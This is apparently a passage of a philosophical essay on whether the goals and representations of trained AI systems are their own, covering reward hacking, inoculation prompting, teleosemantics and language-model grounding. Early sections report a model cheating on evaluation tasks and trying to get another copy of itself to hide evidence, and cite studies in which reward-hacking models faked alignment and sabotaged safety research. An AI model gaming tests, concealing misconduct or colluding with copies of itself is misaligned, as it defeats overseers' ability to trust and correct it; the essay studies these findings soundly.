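A hypothetical example shows how the differences get so large. A model attempts one long task ten times, solving it properly twice, failing four times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if cheating counts as success, and 33 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded. The task falls within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide.

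METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Judging by other test scores and the long-term trend, it thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. METR was testing the model, not training it, so these scores didn't change how it behaves. But a developer who trained a model on similar tasks would also have to decide how to score cheating, and counting it as success would reward it.

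The model also concealed some of its misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Such concealment is hard to explain unless the model had some representation of what people would object to, though training could perhaps produce it as a mere habit. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks more like the tax lawyer than like Sims's towers. If so, its cheating doesn't show that it lacked the designers' concept of solving a task.

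### The same reward with a different instruction

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes a study published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests that the models could fool. Some models learned to get reward by exploiting this flaw, which is called *reward hacking*. Those models also started to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tests. They faked agreement with their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The spread of misbehavior from one narrow kind to many others is called *emergent misalignment*.

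The researchers then changed the training prompt to describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour, even though the rule for giving rewards was the same. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

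Jose and Stastny got similar results with a smaller set-up. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Without a special prompt, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models whose prompt called reward hacking acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned it. But Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from the technique.

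A new prompt can change the answers a model writes during training, and so which answers get rewarded. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this complication by using supervised learning, with identical training answers in every condition. The answers were programs that passed a visible test but didn't solve the problem. A model trained on them with a prompt requesting such programs later cheated less on ordinary requests than a model trained on them without that request. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from having different prompts in training and testing.

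### Does the interpretation come from human text?

A natural explanation is that the model interprets its own cheating. Cheating without permission is what a bad agent does, so the model becomes more like a bad agent in general, whereas cheating that the prompt allows is only following instructions. The reward does not distinguish between these cases, so the model would have to get the distinction from somewhere else, most obviously from the human writing in its pretraining data.

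Some of the evidence supports this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, which also produces emergent misalignment. A prompt that called the model malicious largely prevented the misalignment, and so did one describing its code as often containing subtle errors. A prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not. So the effect depends on what the words mean, and the model learned the meaning of "malicious" mostly from text.

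Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt describing the training answers makes them less surprising to the model. In this kind of training, the push on a word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If a model learning from Spanish answers gives the next Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish" and the probability is already 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Models trained with this kind of prompt on Spanish answers in capital letters learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

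The helpful association can also come from training that researchers design. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect. This suggests that earlier training matters, whether its material came from millions of writers or a few researchers.

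A less flattering explanation is that the model only learns to connect bad behaviour with a certain kind of prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation roughly this way, as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the prompts people normally use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time under the training prompt and almost never without it. This result is consistent with either a habit tied to a prompt or an agent that cheats only when asked to.

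Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence for the unflattering explanation. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly under prompts that resembled the training prompt, even prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring out misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code. A person who understood the original instruction would not react like this. The problem shrank but did not disappear when models learned from their own answers or from answers that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds that the unwanted behaviour can also appear under unrelated prompts.

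Jose and Stastny tried to change how a model interpreted reward hacking before it received any reward. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when a questioner argued against it. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, higher than models that had never seen the documents. Documents that instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did change what the model learned in the intended direction. Jose and Stastny think that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

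So the same reward can teach different things depending on what a model has learned before, but a model's statements about cheating don't reliably predict what it will learn. Models probably learn to associate cheating with general wickedness from human writing, since characters who cheat in stories often do worse things later. None of these experiments tested this directly by training a model on text without that association. If this explanation is right, the model inherited its concept of cheating from a very large number of writers, not from the person who wrote the reward function.

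### Reward as a cause of change

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks people misunderstand what rewards do. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his view, a reward strengthens whatever was going on in the agent shortly before it arrived, and the agent need not represent or want the reward.

His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. In the simplest case the update is

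Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes this action more likely. The reward r only determines the size of the change and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The formula does not require r to be among the agent's inputs.

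Turner imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin and gets a reward when a person then presses a button. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its ways of recognising and moving rubbish. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would train it to care about the button, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

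Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies the reward as much as for getting the reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise their number of descendants. He also thinks proofs like the one for Q-learning are irrelevant to capable agents in the real world, because the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

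CoinRun fits Turner's account well. Even the critic, which the researchers trained to predict reward, responded to the end of the level and not to the coin. But his claim is less convincing for some other algorithms. The light-seeking robot chose its actions by their estimated future reward, so it is fair to say it represented reward and acted on it. According to a forum discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

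Turner has since revised part of the argument. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in its training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so in a later reply to his critics, Turner considers it more likely than before that a model could come to seek reward for its own sake. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this by itself, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

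He also says that most reward hacking is different. A model that fools a test has found an unintended way to complete the task and may not care about the reward at all. Even a model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

Slides by de Font Reaulx about reward in people and animals describe a similar tension. Theorists expect reward both to provide simple signals that change the agent and to be what the agent is trying to achieve. If Turner is right, nothing guarantees that the same thing will fill both roles. A designer's reward could then change a learner thousands of times without the learner ever having the designer's goal.

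### Who says it is cheating?

A defender of the view that feedback is inherited from the designer can accept nearly all of this. Sims chose to reward speed, and the falling towers met that standard. They didn't do what he had in mind, but the standard they met still came from him.

The word "cheating" also comes from the observer. METR defines it partly as solving a task outside the "expected evaluation constraints", and the evaluators hold those expectations. Nothing in Sims's simulated world made falling over a failure. The mismatch in his experiment was between his own formula and his own intention. This is evidence that the creatures didn't acquire his concept of walking, but not that they had a different concept of their own.

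Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, describe their role in much the same way. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains that the system searches for solutions while people keep "the meaning of success fixed in a harness", the program that scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited checkers that tested a condition only at separate points. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the checker tests only whole numbers, cos(2πx) passes. It equals 1 at every whole number, but falls to −1 halfway between them.

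This reply works less well for CoinRun. Nobody wrote down "go right" as a standard, and going right earns nothing when the coin is somewhere else. The designers caused the agent to go right by putting every training coin at that end, but they didn't intend to, much as parents pass on an accent without meaning to teach one. This kind of inheritance doesn't transfer a *meaning* from the designers to the agent. It also doesn't seem to violate Taddeo and Floridi's rule against supplying meanings from outside, since the researchers who alternated food and poison didn't know they were supplying anything.

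A designer's concept can still get into a system gradually, through corrections. Sims saw that his towers weren't walking and changed the test. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the most time-consuming part was revising the set-up until the score matched the intended mathematical goal. Each revision rules out something the designer didn't mean, so the measure can come closer to the concept. But this happens only where somebody notices a mistake, and in all these cases the designer, not the learner, noticed it.

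## Whether a history of selection gives representations content of their own

The designers of CoinRun didn't mean to teach their agents to go right, so if the agents' internal states are about anything, that meaning didn't come from anyone's intention. It might have come from the training. In *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, a state's content depends on its function. On most of these theories, its function depends on what earlier states of the same kind did that led evolution or learning to keep them. If such a theory is true, a designer can choose the reward without being the source of what the trained system's states mean.

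Functions matter here because they allow for error. Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* that all representations have truth conditions. The belief that the shop is open, for example, is true if the shop is open and false if it isn't. A mere correlation can't be false, as Christiansen and Chater pointed out about the network that responds to person-shaped shadows. A thing with a function, however, can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

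### Dretske, Millikan and Shea

Fred Dretske started from the difference between what a signal indicates and what it is supposed to indicate. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring doesn't indicate that someone is at the door. It misleads us only because we gave the bell that job. Dretske called this an assigned function, and he wanted to find functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. He thought that learning could produce them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions, which come to this:

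1. An internal state R correlates with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce some behaviour when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. After the bird has eaten a few and found them tasty, that state starts to control its pecking. The state now has the function of indicating red pellets, so the bird makes a mistake if it pecks at a red bead.

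The light-seeking robot seems to satisfy these conditions. Its sensor reads 1 in the light, and Q-learning connects that reading to staying put because the reading comes with light and the light comes with reward. So the reading represents light, even though a person decided that light should bring a reward. If the designer had soldered the sensor to the brake instead, the robot would behave the same way, but its reading would have only an assigned function. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. That claim fits his theory much less well than what he once wrote to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we could make an artefact that *acquired* meaning of its own, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation.

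Ruth Millikan lets evolution provide functions too. She determines a state's content by looking at what uses the state and asking what must be true for that use to succeed. Suppose the robot gets a reward whenever its solar cell charges its battery, and someone shines a torch at it, bright enough to trigger the sensor but too faint to charge anything. Dretske would presumably count the reading as correct, because there is light. On Millikan's theory, the reading means something closer to "energy here", because staying put helped only when there was energy, so the reading is false under the torch.

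They disagree more sharply about robots that evolved to seek light and never learn. Dretske held that there are no innate concepts or beliefs, partly because he didn't want to credit plants with thoughts. One of his examples was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must correlate with the season. But a newly hatched cuckoo pushes other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and Dennett argued, plausibly, that if trial and error within one life can give a state its function, so can trial and error over many generations.

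Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is the most permissive of these. He begins with results that a system achieves reliably in varying conditions, and asks what has made that behaviour stable. The cause can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping an organism alive. A state's content depends on which of its correlations explains how the system achieves the result. Shea has good reason not to count everything that persists because of its effects. Butlin mentions a hose that keeps leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

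On Shea's theory, the light-seeking robot qualifies through learning, since it reaches the lamp from either half of the room and feedback has stabilised this behaviour. It is less clear whether a robot could also qualify through persistence, because a robot with a flat battery doesn't fall apart as a starved bacterium does.

For Dretske and Millikan, two systems can be physically identical but differ in content. Philosophers illustrate this with "swampman", a perfect copy of a person that forms by accident in a swamp. The robot is a less fanciful example. It has two situations and two actions, so it can behave in only four ways. If its estimates start out random, about one robot in four will seek the light before it has learned anything. On these theories, that robot's reading doesn't yet represent light, but the same reading in a trained robot with the same estimates does. Mark Bickhard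 objects that a difference in history alone can't matter to what a system does now.

Jerry Fodor found a related problem in Dretske's account. If the bird pecks at a red bead while it is still learning, the bead is arguably part of what it learns from, so its state comes to mean "pellet or bead", whereas the same peck a week later is an error. Fodor asked what marks the end of the learning period. Any line seems arbitrary for birds, but many artificial networks have a sharper one, because their developers stop changing the connections before people start to use the networks.

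### Does it matter who chose the standard?

Someone who thinks trained systems have only borrowed meanings can accept that content depends on function and still argue as follows:

1. If a state has its content because of its function, then its content is derived whenever its function is derived.
2. A function is derived whenever someone else chose the standard by which selection or learning kept the state.
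3. In systems that learn from rewards, a designer chose that standard.
4. So the states of these systems have only derived content.

The two sides disagree about the second premise. People who breed racing pigeons keep the birds that get home fastest, and most of them neither know nor care how the birds navigate. Suppose that over many generations this improves the pigeons' sense of the Earth's magnetic field. A brain state that indicates north then has that function because tracking north got birds home, not because any breeder assigned it. The breeders' choice of speed explains why there was a competition, but birds with that state won because it tracked north.

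The same is partly true of the robot. If the designer reverses the sign of the reward, the robot learns to leave the light instead of staying in it. On Dretske's theory, its reading represents light in both cases. On Millikan's theory, the content could change from something like "reward here" to something like "penalty here", because different conditions now make the behaviour succeed. So whether a designer's choice affects content depends on which version of teleosemantics is right as well as on who made the choice.

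### The coin machine and the survival robot

Dennett asked what the second premise would imply about people. He started with an American vending machine that enters a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. It also enters Q, by mistake, when someone inserts a metal slug of the right size and weight. Q counts as detecting quarters, and not "quarters or slugs", only because of the purposes of the machine's makers and users.

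Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued coins that vending machines built for American quarters can't distinguish from quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If such a machine moves to Panama, the local coins become the correct ones and American quarters become slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett agreed with Millikan that the machine's new function depends on selection. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the machine because it could detect the local coins, it is correct to accept even the first one, but if the machine arrived by accident, its acceptance of the first coin has no meaning.

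Fodor thought the example was irrelevant to minds, because machines have only derived meaning. So Dennett described a more impressive machine. Suppose you have yourself frozen in a capsule until 2401 so that you can see the twenty-fifth century. Nobody will look after the capsule, so you build a robot around it. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries without your help, and it may have to bargain with other people's robots for supplies. It will form projects of its own, and another robot might persuade it to adopt one that kills you. On Fodor's view, its plans and errors are still only derived from your purpose in building it.

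The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett pointed out that this is the same story. His argument was roughly this:

1. The survival robot's states have only derived content, because its design served something else's interests.
2. Our own design likewise served the replication of our genes.
3. So our states have only derived content too.

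Dennett accepted this conclusion. He also inferred that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and that when the evidence about a function supports two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that you planned the robot, whereas nobody planned us. He answered that natural selection can favour something for one reason and not another without representing either reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. But this answer creates a difficulty for his conclusion. Derived content is content that somebody assigns to a state or reads into it. If natural selection represents nothing, it has no meanings to pass on, and calling our thoughts "derived" stretches the word. The argument works better as a challenge to its first premise. If serving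 outside interests is enough to make a robot's content derived, it makes ours derived too, so anyone who thinks our thoughts have content of their own needs some other reason to deny it to the robot.

The philosopher John Searle held that human mental states involve understanding, and that we speak metaphorically when we attribute thoughts to a computer because of the program it runs. He later argued that functions also depend on observers. It is a fact that hearts pump blood, but on his view we call this their *function* only because we value survival. If he is right, no theory based on functions can account for intrinsic content. A defender of such a theory can answer that the history of selection is also a fact, and that it explains why there are hearts. This answers part of Searle's objection, but it is less clear that history alone makes a weak heart a *failure* rather than just a heart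 whose history will differ from now on.

Fodor also believed in intrinsic content, but he wanted to explain error without evolution. Suppose you see a cow in bad light and say "horse". He argued that you would not have said it unless "horse" were already connected to horses, whereas you could call horses "horse" without ever mistaking a cow for one. So the error depends on the correct use, but not the other way round. Dennett replied that this assumes what it should explain. If your word really meant "horse, or anything that looks like one in bad light", then calling the cow "horse" would be correct, and there would be no error to explain.

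Fodor's test may also fail to find errors in the light-seeking robot. A loose wire that made the sensor read 1 would do so even if light didn't, so the error wouldn't depend on the correct use.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics has its own version of this problem. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. The state that triggers its tongue could mean "fly", "food", or "small dark moving thing". The frog has made an error about the pellet on the first two readings but not on the third.

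The frog's ancestry doesn't seem to settle whether its representation means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If 98 of every 100 small dark moving things in the ancestral pond were flies, a frog that snapped at all of them caught 98 flies in 100 attempts. Its catch and its number of offspring were the same whichever description we use.

Millikan would say that the state means something like "food", because snapping helped frogs only when there was food. Theorists who emphasise what the frog's eye can distinguish prefer "small dark moving thing". The food explains why frogs have the response, and the darkness and movement explain how it works.

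The same choice comes up with fish, many of which have wiring that responds to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such a pattern is nearly always another animal facing the fish. The wiring's response could therefore mean "symmetrical pattern" or "someone is looking at you". The second reading would explain why the response makes the fish turn and prepare to flee. Dennett thought that in such cases there is no fact about exactly what the state means.

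This imprecision is a problem for anyone who wants precise intrinsic content, but human words have it too. Imagine people who have a word for the gas that bubbles up from their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they use the same word. Nothing in their past determines whether they have made a mistake. Imprecise content may still be content, so a frog's state could be about something like flies or food without being about anything more exact.

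Engineers studying goal misgeneralisation, their version of the problem, can repeat the training. A researcher could raise frogs' descendants, or simulated frogs, in a pond with as many pellets as flies, and see what they come to snap at. But the new frogs would have a different history, so on a historical theory their states might have a different content, and the experiment wouldn't show what the original frogs' states had meant.

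### Networks that evolved to remember

All these theories need internal states that carry information about the world and that selection keeps for that reason. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, measured whether such states appear when networks evolve to do a task. They didn't want to count a state that merely copies the senses. A digital camera's memory matches the scene in front of the lens, but only because the lens delivered it. So they defined representation, R, as the information that the network's internal states M share with the environment E, over and above what its sensors S already provide:

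R = H(E : M | S)

We can read R as the uncertainty about the world that remains when we know the sensor readings, minus the uncertainty that remains when we also know the internal states. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the sensors read the same in both cases. Knowing the readings then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its direction. If an internal unit always records the direction correctly, R is 1 bit. If the unit is right nine times out of ten, R is about 0.53 bits. If it only repeats the current sensor readings, R is zero.

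The agents moved sideways along the bottom of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high. In each trial, one block fell diagonally to the left or right, and the agent had to catch it if it was two squares wide and avoid it if it was four squares wide. Each agent had four upward-pointing sensors with a gap in the middle, so five of the eight possible patterns of readings could come from a block of either size. To do well, an agent had to compare readings from different moments, which takes memory.

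Each agent faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Its selection score was multiplied by 1.1 for every success and divided by 1.1 for every failure. An agent that got 60 right therefore scored 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and one that got 50 right scored 1.1²⁰, or about 7. The formula had no term for memory or for the direction of the block.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved ordinary neural networks and networks made of logic gates, which they called Markov brains. Each network had four sensors, ten internal units and two outputs. They did 200 runs with each type, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

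| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 80 of 80, in 18 runs | 77 of 80 |
| R over the generations | Rose | Rose, but less |
| Correlation between R and fitness at the end | 0.55 | −0.10, not significant |

The Markov brains' actions also became harder to predict from their latest sensor readings, which suggests that their internal states were influencing those actions.

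This is decent evidence that selection for a result can produce states that carry information the designer didn't specify. It is weaker evidence that selection kept those states *because* of the information, which is what Dretske's third condition requires. A unit could record the block's direction without anything else in the network using it, and testing this would require disabling such units. The neural networks also complicate the case, because the fitter ones didn't have higher R. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that neural networks of this type have trouble forming memories.

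The measure also depends on what the experimenters count as the environment. Their environment had 1,600 possible states, which they reduced to four yes-or-no facts, including the block's size and direction. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. A network might have carried a lot of information about something they left out. So R can show that a network's state carries information about direction, but it can't determine whether the state means "moving left" or "will land to my left".

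### Functions and goals in trained systems

Dretske offered his conditions as an account of agency as well as meaning. Butlin argues that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from correctly labelled examples. Some pattern of activity in it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies all of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be an agent or to be trying to do anything.

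Butlin argues that training gave AlexNet functions but no goals. A heart has a function without having a goal, and so does the part of AlexNet that responds to pandas. On his account, a system has goals only if it comes to act as it does because its actions lead to later situations in which it can do well.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can go through the left door, which gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing more, or the right door, which gives no reward but leads to a room with a reward of 10. It uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9. The first time it collects the 10, its estimate of that action's value rises from 0 to 5. The next time it goes through the right door, its estimate for that door rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Its estimate for the left door can never exceed 1, so it now prefers the right door because of what that door leads to. Butlin thinks this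 kind of history gives a whole system a goal.

AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin excludes some other systems for similar reasons. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best gets rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. A second robot trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's choices would go through the same door and still not be an agent, because only the first robot's training depended on what the door led to. A robot that has stopped learning remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* goes further and finds that systems that search ahead using a model of the environment may be capable of acting for reasons.

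The robot in the corridor has a goal in Butlin's sense, although a person put the rewards there. His account therefore separates having a goal from having chosen the standard behind it. It doesn't show that a trained agent's standard is its own. But if he is right, Müller's complaint that Steels's robots succeed only from their programmers' point of view is too hasty, at least for agents that learn from the consequences of their actions.

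AlexNet also shows how much a designer's labels can affect function, even on a theory that ignores intentions. If the people who labelled the pictures had called every raccoon a panda, training would have kept whatever pattern responded to both animals. The pattern's function depends on what the labels tracked, which was what people called things, whereas the pigeon breeders' opinions about north had no effect on what was selected.

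### Do language models' states have functions that involve the world?

A language model that has only learned to predict text seems the least likely of all to have representations with content of their own. Butlin doesn't count such models as agents, because during training their predictions don't affect what they see next. Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of these models' states can be about the world. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal in February 2026.

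Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build something out of coconuts. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. The messages still seem to mean nothing to the octopus.

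People use "grounding" for at least five things. A representation of dogs could connect to actual dogs, to a mental image of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to what the other person in a conversation means, or to a store of facts about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the connection to actual dogs, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem. This counts against Harnad's proposal, since linking a symbol to a sensory image only connects one representation to another and leaves unexplained how the image came to be about dogs. It also means that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. For example, a model that learns to match pictures with captions might have states whose only function is to do that matching.

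Their requirements are instead close to Dretske's and Millikan's. A state must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet. People mostly write "Paris" near "France" because of where Paris is, so the text carries information about geography, and a model that learns from the text can carry it too.

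The second requirement is harder to meet. Los Angeles is east of Reno, but many people think it is west. Suppose that 70 percent of the sentences about this in a model's training text get it wrong. The training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that gives the wrong direction a probability of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives the right direction a probability of 0.99 gets 3.23. So where the text and the world differ, this training favours states that track the text.

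Coelho Mollo and Millière put most weight on the later stage of training, when developers adjust the model to people's preferences. A rater with a map will prefer the answer that puts Los Angeles to the east. Training then strengthens whatever in the model produced that answer, and a state that tracks where cities are will be strengthened because of what it tracks. The answer's success now depends on the world as well as on which words usually follow. They also argue that prediction alone can sometimes give states the function of tracking the world. That is plausible where most of the text is accurate, because tracking the facts is then a good way to predict the sentences.

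They don't claim that these models understand language, know what they mean, or have any idea of truth. This matters for the objection in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which is mainly about speakers. Whether "I'm at the bank" is about money or a river depends on what the speaker intended. The paper argues that all linguistic expressions need intentions or similar attitudes to fix their meaning, and that language models don't have them. One could accept this about the model's *sentences* and still think that some of its internal states represent things, since a frog's brain state can represent something without a speaker. But the paper also argues that a model trained only on text has no information about the things its words refer to. That seems too strong, given how much geography one can recover from where the word "Paris" appears in text.

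Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the only kind relevant to language models but still considers the problem unsolved. The dispute has therefore moved from what sort of connection to look for to whether training on text, or on people's reactions to text, ever creates one. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a blog post about the paper that models have also changed since 2023, and now more often work with images and inside systems that use tools. A model that runs a search or a program gets some of its feedback from the results, as Butlin's agents do.

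The experiments with random rewards suggest a limit on the argument from feedback. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more Python, but because they didn't depend on whether the answers were right, they can't have strengthened any state for what it indicated. So changing in response to feedback isn't enough to give a state a function of this kind; the feedback also has to depend on whether the state was tracking something.

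Preference training has a less obvious version of the frog's problem. Suppose raters judge 100 answers and are wrong about the facts in five cases. A state that tracks the facts leads to the answer they prefer 95 times, and a state that tracks their beliefs does so 100 times. If training can produce either state, it will favour the second, and the model's state will then be about what raters believe. If training produces only the first, that state could still have the function of tracking the facts despite the five failures, just as the frog's state could be about food although the frog sometimes catches a pellet. To find out which state a model has, researchers would have to test it on questions where the raters were wrong.

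## Error that matters to the system itself

Researchers who test a language model on questions its raters got wrong may find that one of the model's states tracks the raters' opinions rather than the facts. This discovery need not change anything in the model. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks that error only an observer can detect isn't enough for meaning. On his theory, a state represents something *for a system* only if the system can sometimes detect that the state is wrong. He also thinks nothing can go right or wrong for a system unless its continued existence depends on its own activity. If he is right, feedback is a system's own only if the system can detect failure and has something to lose by failing.

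### Finding out without an observer

Bickhard calls the first requirement *system-detectable error*. It faces an old sceptical argument. To check whether your belief about a tree is true, you would have to compare the belief with the tree, but you have only what you see and feel, which are more representations. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) thinks philosophers are wrong to dismiss this argument as an idle puzzle, because a system that could never detect its own errors could never learn from them.

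His solution is that a system can compare what it expected to happen inside itself with what did happen there. In another paper, *Interaction and Representation*, he gives the example of a frog that sees a fly. In steps, it comes to this:

1. Something in the frog's visual system responds to the fly. This response only sorts situations into kinds, and doesn't yet represent anything.
2. The response sets up an indication that the frog could flick its tongue and eat. If the frog also sees a hawk's shadow, a second indication points to jumping into the water.
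3. Each indication comes with an internal state that the action should lead to. A pointer to this state, like those in computer programs, is enough, so the frog doesn't need a further representation of it.
4. The frog selects one of the actions and tries it.
5. It either enters the indicated state or doesn't, and this can affect what it does next.

The frog's indication that it can flick its tongue and eat can be false, because this works only in some surroundings. The frog doesn't have to represent what those surroundings are like. On this theory, which Bickhard calls *interactivism*, the frog's state is about the chance to flick its tongue and eat, not about flies. Similarly, the light-seeking robot's sensor reading of 1 wouldn't represent light. Only the expectation that staying put will have a good result could be true or false.

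Bickhard thinks that representing an object consists in having a stable group of expectations about what one can do with it. He takes an example from the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child sees the front of a toy block. The child can expect to see the back by turning the block over, and to be able to drop it or chew it. These possibilities lead to one another, and they remain when the child puts the block in a box and leaves the room, but not if someone burns it.

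The light-seeking robot can already detect, without being told, that an expectation has failed. After long training with r = 1, its estimate for moving out of the dark is 10. If someone then unplugs the lamp and the robot moves but finds only more darkness, the correction is 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10) = −0.5, and the estimate falls to 9.5. This first requirement is therefore fairly easy to build, and Bickhard accepts that machines could have representations of his kind.

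He gives less credit to networks that only learn to sort their inputs. They can help to set up indications, as the frog's visual system does, but they make no predictions about what will follow. In supervised learning, only the training program registers a wrong answer, and once training stops, a wrong answer has no effect on the network. A language model generating text seems to be in a similar position. It predicts the next word, but the word it chooses becomes the next word, so nothing contradicts the prediction. This changes if the model runs a program and reads the result.

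Bickhard extends his argument about detectable error to learning. He says that a system can correct itself only if its errors make some difference inside it, and that any apparent learning is otherwise "pre-formed or pre-designed". This is plausible for a single animal or robot but less so for populations, since artificial evolution can improve controllers that never register their own failures. Karl Sims, for example, did not design his falling towers in advance. Bickhard could reply that the scoring program detects the failures, but then the system that learns is the whole experiment and not any creature in it.

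### Two lions

Teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on its history of selection, fails Bickhard's test. Bickhard grants that a history-based theory such as Ruth Millikan's allows for error, because content fixed by the past can fail to fit what is there now. But he objects that a frog snapping at a pebble has no access to this content. It can't compare the pebble with what its ancestors' snapping was for, so the snap is an error only for someone who knows about frogs' evolution.

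Bickhard makes the objection more general with an example borrowed from Millikan. Like swampman, a lion springs into existence with no ancestors, and it is identical to a lion in the zoo. On a history-based theory, the zoo lion's heart has the function of pumping blood, but the new lion's heart has no function. Yet both hearts pump, and either lion would die if its heart stopped. Bickhard concludes that functions defined this way make no difference to what happens in an animal.

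Barandiaran (2002), in *Function*, reports Millikan's reply that such doubles are logically possible but never occur. She adds that a definition which credits the double with functions describes only the marks by which we recognise functions. Similarly, yellow and black stripes help us recognise wasps, but they don't make a hoverfly a wasp.

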